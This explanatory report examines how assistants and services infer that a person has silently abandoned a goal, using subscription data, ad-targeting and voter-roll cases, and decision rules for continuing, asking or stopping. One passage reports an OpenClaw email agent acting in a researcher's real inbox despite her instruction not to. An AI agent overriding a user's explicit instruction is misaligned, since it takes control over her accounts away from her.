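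The best check is to wait until the temptation has gone. If Ruth is rested on Saturday and again thinks Spanish is worth the trouble, Tuesday was a lapse. If she still thinks it isn't, she has more likely changed her mind. The check isn't perfect, because someone who excuses her lapses for long enough may come to believe the excuses even when she is rested. By then she has given up the goal, even if she did so only by making excuses.

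### Why the date matters

Some theories of well-being hold that a person benefits when she gets what she wants. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) asks when she benefits if she wants something at one time and gets it at another. In his main example, Gary is 21, loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, and at 30 his company posts him there for two years. Choo thinks getting what he once wanted does Gary no good, and several other philosophers agree about such cases.

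*Concurrentism* explains this verdict by requiring that a person still have a desire when she benefits from its satisfaction. Suppose Ruth asked her assistant in January to petition the local library for a shelf of Spanish novels, and the library puts one up on October 1. On this view, the shelf doesn't benefit her if she gave up Spanish in June, but it benefits her for a month if she gave it up in November. She has been silent since May in both cases, so the assistant can't observe the date that determines whether it helped her. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds that she must also know about the shelf. If she hears of it only in December, after losing interest, she doesn't benefit even from the month when she still wanted it.

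The opposing view is that people can benefit from getting something they no longer want. Dorsey and Bruckner hold that the benefit occurs at the time of the desire, so a shelf that arrives in October would retroactively make Ruth's spring better. Lin has explored another option, that Ruth benefits in October whether or not she still cares.

Choo argues against both with two principles. The first is that nothing benefits a person at a time when it doesn't appeal to her, which rules out October if she lost interest in June. The second rules out the spring, because it says a benefit can't occur before everything it requires has happened, just as nobody has tenure a month before the university approves it.

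One objection is that Gary wanted to live in Japan only if he would still want to when the time came, so he never got what he wanted. Choo replies that some desires carry no such condition. He wants to look after his wife when they are old, whether or not he feels like it then. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food, also seems to have an unconditional desire. On Choo's view, if she permanently stops caring about her diet, satisfying that old desire no longer benefits her, but refusing her junk food may still benefit her by keeping her well enough to do other things she wants.

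Choo doesn't fully accept the concurrence requirement, however. His character Helen takes up singing seriously at fifty and hopes that she sang well as a student, when she didn't care whether she did. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, that is good for her now, although the singing and the desire never overlapped. If his wife were unfaithful to him on the moon, he adds, it would be bad for him in Singapore, and he asks why a gap in time should matter when a gap in space doesn't. Bradley answers that we speak of how well someone's life is going at a time but never at a place. Choo admits that not everyone shares his reactions to both Gary and Helen. The dispute about Helen doesn't affect the case of Ruth's library shelf, since Choo and the concurrentists agree that the shelf is worthless to her if she gave up in June.

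### Three labels and how they fail

Researchers who build or test a detector have to label whether each person has given up a goal, even though philosophers disagree about what settles this. In practice, they use one of three criteria: the person doesn't return within a fixed period, she says she has given up, or she deletes her account or app.

A fixed window is the easiest method to apply, because it requires only the activity log. But it mislabels everyone who returns after the window ends. More than half of the long-term Argus users came back at least once after a break of over 90 days, so a 90-day rule would have labeled each of them as having quit at some point. These errors are easy to miss, because a program trained on these labels is also tested on them. In the earlier calculation with dormant learners, only half of the people still silent after 14 weeks had given up. A program that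 perfectly predicted who would stay silent for 14 weeks would therefore get a perfect score while being wrong about half of the people it labeled as quitters.

With a one-year window, 87% of the people labeled as having given up would really have done so, if all dormant learners return at the same rate. But the researcher must then discard anyone who stopped during the last year of the data, because their absences are too short to judge. A researcher who takes every return as proof that the person held the goal all along will also be wrong more often with a longer window. If Ruth gave up Spanish in June, fell in love with an Argentinian in September and took lessons in October, she was learning Spanish for a new reason and had formed a new goal. If she returns for the old reason and has kept up her payments and vocabulary lists, it is more likely that she never gave up.

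Self-report can provide information that the log leaves out, but the answer depends heavily on the question. Many people who have given up the goal of speaking Spanish would still like to speak it, so most of them will say yes if asked, "Would you like to speak Spanish?" Asking "Do you plan to take a lesson this month?" will lead people who have only paused until their exam is over to say no. Ruth may also answer differently on a Tuesday when she is tired than on a Saturday when she is rested.

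The wish to think well of oneself, which Holton uses to explain lapses, also affects what people tell researchers about their goals. Someone who drifted away from a goal may say that she decided to stop, which sounds less like failure, or that she is only taking a break, which sounds less like quitting. The same wish may partly explain why so many Fitbit owners who felt guilty said that they would start again.

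Deletion takes some effort and can be observed without asking the person anything, so it looks more trustworthy. But it misses everyone who gives up without deleting anything, and a researcher who counts only deletions will record these people as still committed. A program trained on such labels will learn to identify people who clear things out rather than people who give up. People also delete things for other reasons, such as a full phone, worries about privacy or a better app. Even when the goal has ended, the date of deletion may be a year too late, because someone may only delete things when they need space for photographs.

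The labels have different faults, so they are more reliable together. If someone has been away for a year, has deleted the app, and has said on two occasions that she is finished with Spanish, she has almost certainly given up. Researchers could count people like her as clear cases and mark those whose labels disagree as unknown.

### The question changes the answer

Asking people about a goal can also change the goal, and better wording won't prevent this. If the woman whom Epstein and colleagues' survey reminded of her running app had started running again the next day, her record would have shown a dormant goal that the survey itself had revived. Survey researchers have also found that asking people whether they expect to do something, such as give blood or buy a car, can make them more likely to do it, though this "question-behavior effect" is usually small.

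Asking a person whether she still has a goal can also lead her to abandon it. Holton distinguishes *rehearsing* a resolution, when a person reminds herself of it and perhaps of her reasons, from *reconsidering* it, when she suspends it until she has decided afresh. He compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Under strong temptation, she may be unable to put them back. Telling Ruth "You have a Spanish lesson tonight" invites her to rehearse her resolution, while asking "Do you still want to learn Spanish?" invites her to reconsider it. If she is tired when asked, the question may cause the abandonment that her answer then records.

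Even rehearsal carries some risk. Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to come back. Mischel expected that seeing the reward for waiting would help them, but the children who could see it did far worse than those who couldn't, and about as badly as those who could see the single cookie. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made them reconsider, though the experiments measured only how long they waited. He also cites Karniol and Miller's finding that thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in when the two rewards were of similar size, but seemed to strengthen their resolve when the reward for holding out was much larger. These studies show that a reminder can backfire, but they tested temptations lasting a few minutes, so they don't show how often an assistant's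 reminders would backfire during a language course that lasts for years.

Researchers can measure the effect of asking people about a goal by asking only some of them, chosen at random. Suppose they take 1,000 learners who have been inactive for eight weeks, ask 500 of them whether they still want to learn, and leave the rest alone. Three months later, 200 of the learners they asked have taken a lesson, compared with 150 of the others. The question has then produced about 50 extra returns, a quarter of all the returns in the group they asked. The researchers couldn't tell which 50 learners returned because of the question, or whether it reminded those learners of a goal they still held or led them to resume one they had dropped.

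## What happens when a system misreads the silence?

If Ruth's assistant wrongly keeps her Spanish course going, she loses the price of the course. If it wrongly cancels her Tuesday calls, she may lose a partner she liked. These losses are small, but similar mistakes have hurt other people much more.

### Ads for a baby who had died

In November 2018, Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, delivered a stillborn son. *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram* (Kindelan, 2018) reports that she saw a flood of ads for baby products the first time she picked up her phone afterwards. In an open letter, she asked why companies that could tell she was pregnant could not tell that her baby had died. She had not changed her mind about wanting a child, but the outcome had become impossible, which is another way a goal can end under Cohen and Levesque's definition.

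Brockell listed what the companies could have noticed. She had searched for "baby not moving" and for how to tell practice contractions from early labor. She had posted nothing for three days, which was unusual for her. Then she published an announcement containing the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn", and her friends answered with about 200 crying emoticons. The three days of silence would have meant little alone, since parents of healthy newborns go quiet too, but the announcement was close to conclusive.

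Facebook and Instagram did not reply to Kindelan's questions, so we can only partly explain why the ads continued. One likely reason is that no single company had all the evidence. Brockell's searches went to one company and her announcement to others, while the ads came from maternity shops and from sellers on the craft site Etsy. Another is that advertisers want to know who is pregnant. Brockell had used Instagram hashtags such as #30weekspregnant, according to CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies*. A shop selling prams would pay to reach people who use such hashtags, but it has much less reason to pay to find out who has lost a baby.

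She also tried to tell the systems directly. In the version of the letter printed by the NZ Herald, she describes clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and giving the reason "It's not relevant to me". The ads then changed to nursing bras, strollers and advice on getting a baby to sleep through the night. Brockell concluded that the algorithm had treated her answer as a sign that she had given birth to a healthy child. She inferred this from the ads, but a system that followed the calendar of a normal pregnancy would have shown the same ones.

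A system that made that inference would usually have been right. Brockell cites 24,000 stillbirths a year in the United States, where there are nearly four million births, so about 0.6% of these pregnancies end as hers did. If half of bereaved parents click away an ad for baby products, and one in twenty parents of healthy newborns do, then only about 6% of the parents who click it away are bereaved. A company that measured only accuracy would accept guessing "healthy birth" for all of them, because it would be right 94% of the time. But showing a stroller ad to a grieving parent does far more harm than not showing it to anyone else.

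Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president for advertising, apologized and pointed out that users could hide ads about parenting in their settings. Brockell had known the setting existed but had failed to find it a few days earlier. When she finally changed it, she got an ad about adoption. She proposed that companies switch such ads off automatically based on what people share, since that is how they switch them on.

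Some products give users no way to report a loss. In interview research described by the University of Michigan School of Information, a woman said she could not record her miscarriage in her pregnancy app, so it kept comparing her baby's size to a piece of fruit. In the app's records, she would have looked like any other user who rarely opened it.

### A wedding that did not take place

Lauren Goode, a senior writer at the magazine WIRED, called off her wedding in 2019. In 2021, she wrote that Facebook, Pinterest and the photo app Timehop were still showing her material about marriage, according to a summary in Engadget's *Recommended Reading*.

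These services probably had weaker evidence than the ones Brockell used. Someone who calls off a wedding never uploads photographs of the ceremony, but neither do some people who marry. According to the notes to an episode of WIRED's *Gadget Lab* podcast, such algorithms are poor at detecting big, sudden changes in a person's life. This change was hard for Pinterest to detect because people would have stopped saving pictures of dresses, flowers and table settings after either a wedding or a cancellation.

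Features that bring back old photographs often choose a picture because its anniversary has come around, regardless of whether the owner is still interested in the subject. Exponential decay would gradually have removed weddings from Goode's profile on a site that ranked topics by recent clicks, but it would not stop a photograph of a dress fitting from returning on the same date every year.

### Paying for something one no longer wants

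Neither case shows how common false persistence is. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) provides the best measurement, using records from a large American payment card network. A monthly subscription renews automatically, so a subscriber who does nothing keeps paying. But when her card expires or she loses it, she usually has to give the company the new card's details, and if she does nothing that month, the subscription ends. If subscriptions end much more often in those months, many subscribers were probably paying before without having decided to.

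Einav and colleagues studied ten large services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security, and followed 635,021 subscriptions for about two years. They chose subscriptions whose owners had replaced a card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, and 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and gas returned almost exactly to its earlier level on the new cards, so most people had not switched to another card and moved their subscriptions there. The researchers could not check this directly because they could not link different accounts belonging to one person.

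To turn the drop into an estimate of wasted money, the study uses a simple model. The value v of a subscription to a person, after subtracting its price, changes a little every month:

v this month = ρ × (v last month) + a random change

The number ρ sets how much of last month's value carries over. Once v falls below zero, she would be better off canceling, but she considers doing so in only a fraction λ of months. In the model, everyone considers it when a card is replaced. The average estimate of λ was 0.18. At that rate, a person who stops wanting a service and never wants it again would pay for (1 − λ)/λ further months, or about four and a half. Ruth gave up her course in May. If she behaved like that average subscriber and had no assistant, she would cancel it around the end of September.

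The services differed greatly. The table shows four of them, identified in the study only by letter. The figures in months are averages over ten simulated years and exclude people who would not cancel in that time however attentive they were.

| Service | Chance of considering it in a given month | Months subscribed | Months if always attentive | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
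| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| A | 11% | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% |
| I | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |

Across all ten services, inattention raised revenue by an average of 87%. A second model, which assumes that people notice the subscription every month but find canceling a nuisance, gives an average of 120%. The card records fit both explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, partly because other research comparing the two has found this. The difference matters for an assistant because a reminder would help someone who has forgotten a subscription, but someone who dreads the cancellation form needs the assistant to fill it in.

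The figures measure revenue and months of payment, not how many subscribers are paying for something unwanted at any moment. The records also don't show whether anyone watched a film or read a newspaper. If a subscriber still valued her newspaper but overlooked the email about her expired card, the inattention model would count her as having decided to cancel, which would exaggerate the effect. But some companies can update card details automatically, so not everyone faces a decision. When Einav and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect on revenue grew.

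### Agents that carry on

Unlike a subscription, which keeps doing one thing, an AI agent may take many actions on an instruction that no longer holds. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw on her email. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), she trusted it because it had worked well on a small practice inbox. In her real inbox, it acted even though her latest instruction was not to. Yue believes the larger inbox filled the agent's working memory, so it began summarizing its instructions and lost the latest one. It may then have returned to what it had been doing in the practice inbox.

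Yue had said what she wanted, so her case is not tacit abandonment. But if her explanation is right, even an explicit withdrawal protects someone only while the agent keeps a record of it. An assistant that summarizes a year of Ruth's messages could lose the one that says "stop booking the calls" and keep the fifty that mention Spanish.

Fortune (2026) contrasts Yue's experience with an enthusiastic essay by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that his agent had worked through the night and "researched that question you had at 11 PM and forgot about." This would often be welcome, since people forget questions they would still like answered. But they also forget questions because they no longer care, and an agent that can't tell the difference will research both.

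*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope when a user changes a request partway through. In one example, a user asks for a daytime flight and later asks for an overnight one instead. Five recent models attempted 181 such web tasks. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also judged whether each model's next few actions fitted each change, so it graded itself as well as the others. The models adjusted promptly to between 67% and 69% of the changes, but met every requirement in only 28% to 43% of the tasks. Many of the tasks would have been hard even without changes.

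On the shorter tasks, all five models scored lower when a new instruction replaced an old one than when it added something. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, satisfied 86% of the requirements when users only added to a request and 70% when they replaced part of it. On the longer tasks, all five scored slightly higher with replacements, so the results don't support a general rule that agents have particular trouble dropping an old requirement. Rewriting the instructions while leaving the browser where it was improved performance. An agent may do better with one current request than with an old request and a series of corrections.

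The user announces the change in every DynaRev task. An agent that misses about a third of announced changes is unlikely to do better when Ruth says nothing.

### Losing something one still wanted

Measurements of false abandonment are much harder to find, but the payment records contain one useful figure. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for a service for at least two months resumed during the 25-month study. A company that erased all of a subscriber's data after two months without payment would have done so too soon for at least a fifth of these accounts, and for more if some resumed after the study ended. Some of these subscribers may have canceled on purpose and later changed their minds, so we can't say that all of them wanted the service throughout.

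Many companies and public bodies erase or withdraw things after a period of inactivity. Since 2023, Google's policy has allowed it to delete a personal account that nobody has used for two years, along with the email, documents and photographs in it. Android phones withdraw permissions from apps that their owners have not opened for a few months. That is sensible for a forgotten game, but a family might open an app for finding a lost relative only once in several years, and discover then that it no longer has access to anyone's location. There seem to be no public figures for how many deleted accounts or withdrawn permissions belonged to people who still wanted them.

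Ohio treated registered voters who had not voted for two years as people who might have moved. It mailed each of them a notice and removed from the voter rolls those who neither answered it nor voted over the next four years. Larry Harmon had stayed at the same address but had skipped several elections. When he went to vote in 2015, he found that the state had removed him. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in 2018, in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute*.

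In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer described the response to about 1.5 million notices that Ohio sent in 2012. Some 60,000 people replied that they had moved, about 235,000 replied that they had not, and more than a million never answered. So about four in five of those who answered still lived at the address the state suspected they had left.

This is not the error rate of the removals, because the 235,000 kept their registrations by answering, and people who really had moved were less likely to receive the notice. The figures can't show how many of the million people who didn't answer were, like Harmon, still living at the same address. If only one in ten were, more than 100,000 people were at risk of losing their registration without having moved. Ohio was inferring where people lived rather than whether they cared about voting, but the effect was the same for someone who had sat out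 a few elections and now wanted to vote.

### Which mistakes come to light

Brockell saw the mistake at once because the ads were on her screen. People shared her letter more than 25,000 times, and many replied with similar stories. One woman had miscarried at twelve weeks and then received packages from a photo company on her due date and for months afterwards. Harmon found out about his removal only because he tried to vote in 2015. If he had stayed at home, neither he nor the state would have learned of the mistake then.

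A recommender's mistakes of this kind may leave even less trace. If the department store stops showing ski equipment to our skier, he won't see that the boots are missing from the front page, and his lack of clicks on skis will seem to confirm that the store was right.

Complaints therefore give developers a distorted count of the two errors. Consider 1,000 learners who have been silent for 14 weeks, half of whom have given up, as in the earlier calculation. An assistant that keeps every course going makes 500 errors. If a fifth of the learners affected notice the charge and complain, the developer gets 100 complaints. An assistant that drops every goal without telling anyone also makes 500 errors. If 200 of the learners affected come back within a year, and one in ten of them realizes what the assistant did and complains, the developer gets 20 complaints. Going by complaints, the developer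 would think dropping goals was five times safer.

False persistence tends to be conspicuous when it puts something in front of a person. Unwanted payments are a partial exception, because they can be as hard to notice as a missing recommendation. Einav and colleagues mention a 2021 survey by the consulting firm West Monroe in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The average respondent actually spent more than three times the first guess.

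The same problem affects what we know about AI agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They then showed examples of such failures to 73 experienced users. Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Neither the Reddit posts nor the failures participants remembered unprompted reliably showed how often each kind of failure happened.

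People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not. Experience may teach users where to look. The ratings from people with experience may also be too high, because those who had been through the failure without noticing it would have answered that it had never happened to them.

One of the failures participants had encountered most often was an agent that used up time and computing power without making progress. Mittal and colleagues found less research on this failure than on any other in their list. It differs from pursuing a goal the user has dropped, but a user who has forgotten that an agent is running will find both equally hard to notice.

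### Who gains from each mistake

A subscription company has little reason to ask whether subscribers still want the service, because it earns money from those who don't. Einav and colleagues estimate that if every subscriber had to make an active choice every six months, the extra revenue from inattention would fall by 45%. For service B, where attentive subscribers would leave after about four months on average, that extra revenue makes up most of the total.

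The burden also falls unequally. In the study, 1.4% of people had used a card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that often goes with limited financial knowledge. They were less attentive, and the ratio of revenue with inattention to revenue without it was on average 75% larger for them. Some companies now help people find and cancel forgotten subscriptions for a recurring fee.

Sellers have some reason to care whether customers forget to cancel, because customers may foresee it. Einav and colleagues describe an experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain with a European newspaper, in which people were less likely to sign up when the subscription would renew automatically. The estimate that inattention nearly doubles revenue leaves out this effect, because it assumes the same people would sign up either way. A company that changed its renewal terms might also change its prices.

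A company that stores people's files for free has the opposite incentive. An account costs money to keep even if nobody opens it, so the company saves money by deleting it. Saving money may not be the motive. Google said it was deleting old accounts for security, since a criminal can more easily take over an account unnoticed when nobody checks it. But a company that saves money on every deletion has little financial reason to look for owners who would have returned in the third year.

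Advertising and nostalgia also give companies a reason to keep showing people reminders. Engadget quotes Goode as writing that photo apps use memories "to boost engagement and make a buck off nostalgia". An upsetting photograph may hold someone's attention as long as a happy one does, and an app that records only viewing time will count both as successes.

A provider's incentives depend on how it charges for its AI assistant. If it takes a commission on every call the assistant books for Ruth, it earns more when the assistant assumes that she still wants to learn. If she pays a flat monthly fee, each search and booking costs the provider money, so it saves when the assistant assumes that she has given up. A company choosing which errors to fix first is likely to notice the ones that cost it money.

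### When stopping meant success

A system can also be right that Ruth has stopped studying Spanish but wrong about why. If she stopped because she now speaks as well as she hoped to, an assistant that records this as giving up may later urge her not to lose heart. If she asks whether to apply for a job in Madrid, it may advise her not to because she "gave up Spanish".

The mistake is more serious when a company makes it about all its users. In Epstein and colleagues' survey, 12% of people who stopped tracking their activity did so because they had learned enough. Suppose the same is true of people who leave a language app, but the company counts everyone who leaves as a failure. When it looks for ways to keep people longer, it might find that learners who reach fluency quickly also leave quickly, and that slower lessons keep them subscribed. It would then count the slower course as an improvement.

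The problem is worse for apps that help people find an apartment or a partner, because nearly everyone they help stops using them. A user who signs a lease and one who gives up because rents are too high may both stop using the app. The company could tell some of these cases apart by asking people why they are leaving or by looking at what they did last. Someone who arranged three viewings and then wrote to a landlord about moving dates has probably found a home.

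On Brockell's reading, the system in her case made the reverse error. It correctly detected that her pregnancy was over, but it treated the end of any pregnancy as a live birth.

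## When should a system continue, ask, pause or stop?

Ruth's assistant can't avoid mistakes, but it can favor the ones that cost her less. Suppose it must either keep her Spanish arrangements running or end them. Let a be the chance that she has given up the goal, C the cost to her if the assistant continues after she has given up, and D the cost if it stops while she still wants to learn. Continuing is a mistake only if she has given up, so its expected cost is aC. Stopping is a mistake only if she hasn't, so its expected cost is (1 − a)D. The assistant should therefore stop when:

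aC > (1 − a)D, or a > D / (C + D)

If wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing are equally bad, the system should stop once the person is more likely than not to have given up the goal. If wrongly stopping is four times as bad, the system should wait until the chance that the person has given up passes 80%.

The threshold can also be very low. In the earlier calculation about ads for baby products, only 6% of the parents who clicked an ad away were bereaved. If showing a stroller ad to a bereaved parent does twenty times as much harm as withholding it from another parent, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. Because 6% is above that, the company should stop showing the ads to anyone who clicks one away, even though 94% of these parents have a healthy baby.

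### When a question is worth asking

Asking has a cost too, k, which covers the interruption and the effort of answering. Suppose Ruth answers with probability q. If she does, the assistant makes neither mistake. If she doesn't, it does whatever it would have done without asking, and that has the smaller of the two expected costs. Asking therefore saves q times the smaller cost on average, and is worthwhile when:

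k < q × min(aC, (1 − a)D)

This assumes that her answers are true, that a missing answer isn't evidence about the goal, and that asking doesn't change what she wants.

The table below uses C = 1, D = 4, k = 0.3 and q = 0.5. The chances of abandonment come from the earlier calculation with dormant learners, and the next three columns give the expected loss from each choice.

| Weeks of silence | Chance of abandonment | Continue | Ask | Stop | Best choice |
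|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 2.68 | Continue |
| 26 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.40 | Ask |
| 52 | 87% | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.52 | Stop |

With these numbers, asking is the best choice when the chance of abandonment is between 60% and 85%, or from about week 22 to week 48. Asking helps most at 80%, where continuing and stopping have the same expected loss. Even there, the benefit before subtracting k, the burden of a question on Ruth, is only 0.4, so the assistant should never ask if k is higher than that. At 26 weeks, the advantage of asking is so small that a slightly more annoying question would remove it.

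The rule is easy to misapply because it treats the decision as final, while the assistant can decide again every week. Suppose that C, the cost of wrongly continuing, covers sixteen weeks of payments. An assistant that compared one week's payment, 1/16, with the full cost of wrongly stopping would set its threshold at 98% and keep paying for almost two years. This comparison is wrong because, if Ruth still wants to learn, stopping next week costs her as much as stopping today. Waiting a week helps only if she comes back during that week, as about one in twenty dormant learners do. If she still holds the goal, the benefit of waiting is therefore 4 × 1/20, or 0.2. The threshold becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 1/16), or 76%, and the assistant stops after about 37 weeks.

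### Pausing instead of stopping

If the assistant can pause the arrangements so that Ruth can restart them with one tap, a wrong guess does her much less harm. Suppose D falls from 4 to 0.4. The threshold then falls to 29%, and the chance of abandonment is already above that after three weeks. Asking is then never worthwhile, since its benefit is at most 0.14 and its burden is 0.3.

The formula leaves out the money that continuing wastes while Ruth's goal is dormant, and counting it makes pausing look even better. After eight silent weeks, nearly every learner in the earlier example has either gone dormant or given up, and pausing the calls suits both groups.

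Pausing doesn't suit arrangements whose value depends on keeping them up while they aren't being used. The weaver who pays to store her loom would lose it if an assistant paused the payments, and a lost place on a waiting list may be impossible to recover. Ruth's two arrangements may also need different treatment. If her conversation partner will hold the Tuesday slot but the course charges a large fee to rejoin, the assistant should pause the calls sooner than the course.

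### When answers and silences mislead

Many of the students studied by Holding and colleagues were still torn months after starting to let go of a goal, so some answers may be wrong. Suppose one in ten is. At 26 weeks, the expected loss from acting on an answer is then 0.1 × (0.65 + 1.40), or about 0.2. The expected loss from asking rises from 0.63 to 0.73, which makes continuing without asking the better choice. If Ruth tells the assistant to cancel, it could reduce the damage from a wrong answer by pausing instead and deleting nothing for a month.

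A missing answer can also be evidence. Suppose 80% of people who still want to learn reply to the question, compared with 35% of those who have given up. If Ruth doesn't reply at 26 weeks, the chance that she has given up rises from 65% to 86%, and the assistant should stop. But people who have given up may be more likely to reply, because they want the charges to end, while those with a dormant goal may be too busy to read their messages. If 60% of people who have given up reply, compared with 35% of those with a dormant goal, a missing answer lowers the chance that Ruth has given up from 65% to 53%.

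A developer can find out whether a missing answer means "no" by following up with a random sample of people who didn't reply. Without that follow-up, treating a missing answer as a "no" is a guess, and a bad one if the message went to an old address.

Each question can also make Ruth less likely to answer the next. An assistant that manages twenty things for her and asks about each every month would send her 240 questions a year. Suppose every question in a month lowers her chance of answering the next by a tenth. At 26 weeks, asking about Spanish is worthwhile only if her chance of answering is at least 46%. That chance is 50% for the first question of the month and 45% for the second, so the Spanish question would have to come first. When deciding whether to ask a question, the assistant should therefore take into account the answers it would discourage, and it should start with the question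 that saves her most.

### Finding a cheaper moment

Eric Horvitz compared the downsides of each option in a similar way in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a person's email and offered to schedule the meetings it mentioned. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if high, it went ahead; and if in between, it asked. Horvitz also studied how long LookOut should wait before offering, since people find an offer annoying while they are still reading the message.

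LookOut had an easier task than Ruth's assistant because its user had the message in front of her and knew whether she wanted to arrange a meeting. Ruth may have to think about her whole autumn to answer a question about Spanish. Good timing could still make the burden of a question much smaller. If she is already talking to the assistant about her calendar, the burden of a question about Tuesdays might be 0.05 instead of 0.3. Asking would then be worthwhile whenever the chance that she has given up is between 10% and about 97%, which includes all three rows of the table.

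*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a more theoretical case for asking. In it, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyze a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the person always makes the right choice and deciding is no burden to her, the robot does at least as well by letting her decide. In this report's notation, k is then 0, q is 1 and every answer is true. Deferring helps less as the person becomes more likely to choose wrongly, so the assistant should ask Ruth when she is rested.

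### What companies do now

Several companies already act on inactivity without estimating probabilities. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can run jobs on a schedule, and its *Disabling and enabling a workflow* explains when it turns them off. Cord Cutters' *Netflix says it'll help cancel your inactive account for you* reprints Netflix's May 2020 announcement. Google has published its policy on inactive accounts, and its *App hibernation* covers the permissions that Android phones withdraw from unused apps. Google's Chrome browser now removes websites' permission to send notifications, as Archit Agarwal describes in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. The language app Duolingo stops sending reminders when a learner keeps ignoring them, and Growth Dives' *20 days of blackmail* records the emails one user received before and after the reminders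 stopped.

| What stops | Period of inactivity | Warning | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs in a public GitHub repository | 60 days without activity in the repository | None in GitHub's instructions | Yes, by enabling each job again |
| A Netflix membership (2020) | One year for members who had never watched anything, two years for those who had stopped | An email or app notice asking the member to confirm | Yes, with profiles and preferences intact for ten months |
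| A personal Google account | Two years | Emails to the account and to any recovery address | Only for a limited time |
| An Android app's permissions | "A few months" | A notice once it has happened | Yes, but the person must grant the permissions again |
| A website's notifications in Chrome | No recent engagement | A notice when it happens | Yes, in Chrome's settings or on the site |
| Duolingo's reminders | Under three weeks in one user's record | A message that the reminders don't seem to be working | Duolingo stops them only "for now" |

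Google's account policy fits the decision rule best. Losing years of email and photographs does people serious harm, so the company waits a long time before deleting an account and warns them more than once. Spam Resource's *It Continues* (2025) describes a warning that gave the owner just over six months to act. The owner may have another six months after the final email to recover the account, according to *Google will delete your account if you don't use it*.

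The policy also makes exceptions for people who have shown that they value the account, such as by buying a digital book or keeping up a subscription. Someone who expects to be away on a military tour, in prison or on a pilgrimage can put the account on hold, and so declare in advance that a goal is dormant. But a grandmother who stores family photographs in a free account and never looks at them gets no exception and has to respond to the warnings.

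Of the rules for which the company states a waiting period, GitHub's has the shortest. One click restarts a job that the rule has turned off, but someone first has to notice that the job has stopped, and the harm from a mistaken stop grows until they do. In April 2025, a member of a web-standards group apologized to its mailing list because GitHub had turned off the job that sent the group its activity summaries, apparently without warning, although the group still wanted them (Emelia, 2025). *PSA*, a notice on a forum for the Julia programming language, warned that the same rule could stop a maintenance job called CompatHelper from sending proposed updates.

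GitHub also measures the wrong activity. It counts repository activity, but a job that sends a weekly summary can work for years without anyone changing the code. To find out whether people still want the summaries, GitHub would need to know whether anyone reads them.

According to the Android Open Source Project, an Android phone tells its owner which apps it has put into hibernation, and opening an app brings it out. But the phone doesn't restore the app's permissions or the alerts it had scheduled. Someone who opens a neglected medication app might reasonably assume that its reminders are running again, when the app may need her permission or have to reschedule them. Google confirmed to The Register (2021) that, to keep people from gaming the system, it had avoided saying precisely how long an app must go unused before it hibernates.

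Chrome's rule makes better use of the evidence. It removes a site's notification permission only if the person rarely engages with the site and the site sends a lot of notifications. People interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications, so ignoring a few is weak evidence that someone no longer wants them. Someone who values a site but clicks on one in a hundred of its notifications would ignore twenty in a row 82% of the time, but two hundred in a row only 13% of the time. Wrongly keeping the permission also does more harm when a site sends a lot of notifications, since each unwanted one interrupts the person.

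In Google's tests, the change greatly reduced the number of notifications while total clicks hardly fell. This is good evidence that people weren't clicking on the notifications that disappeared, but weaker evidence that they didn't want them. A football score or a storm warning can be useful without a click. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports that Chrome was still removing permissions this way in August 2026, and people can review and reverse the removals.

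Duolingo stops only its reminders. Growth Dives recorded one user getting 24 emails in 20 days, including twelve in the first six days, and then a break after a message saying the reminders weren't working. Reminders are a sensible thing to stop first, because a learner who still wants to practice can open the app without them. Stopping after three or four unanswered emails would have been more sensible than stopping after twelve or more.

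Netflix waited much longer than the decision rule would suggest. Canceling an unwatched membership does the member almost no harm if she can rejoin and find everything as she left it, yet someone who stopped watching paid for two years before Netflix asked her to confirm that she wanted to stay. At $15 a month, she would have spent $360. Netflix estimated that less than half a percent of its members met its conditions. It has since said that it normally deletes accounts 24 months after cancellation, so a member who stopped watching would have had around four years before permanently losing her profile.

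### Reminders and confirmations

Netflix canceled unless the member replied. Subscription laws mostly do the opposite: they ensure that customers can cancel, but let charges continue if customers do nothing. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to explain automatic renewals clearly, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it.

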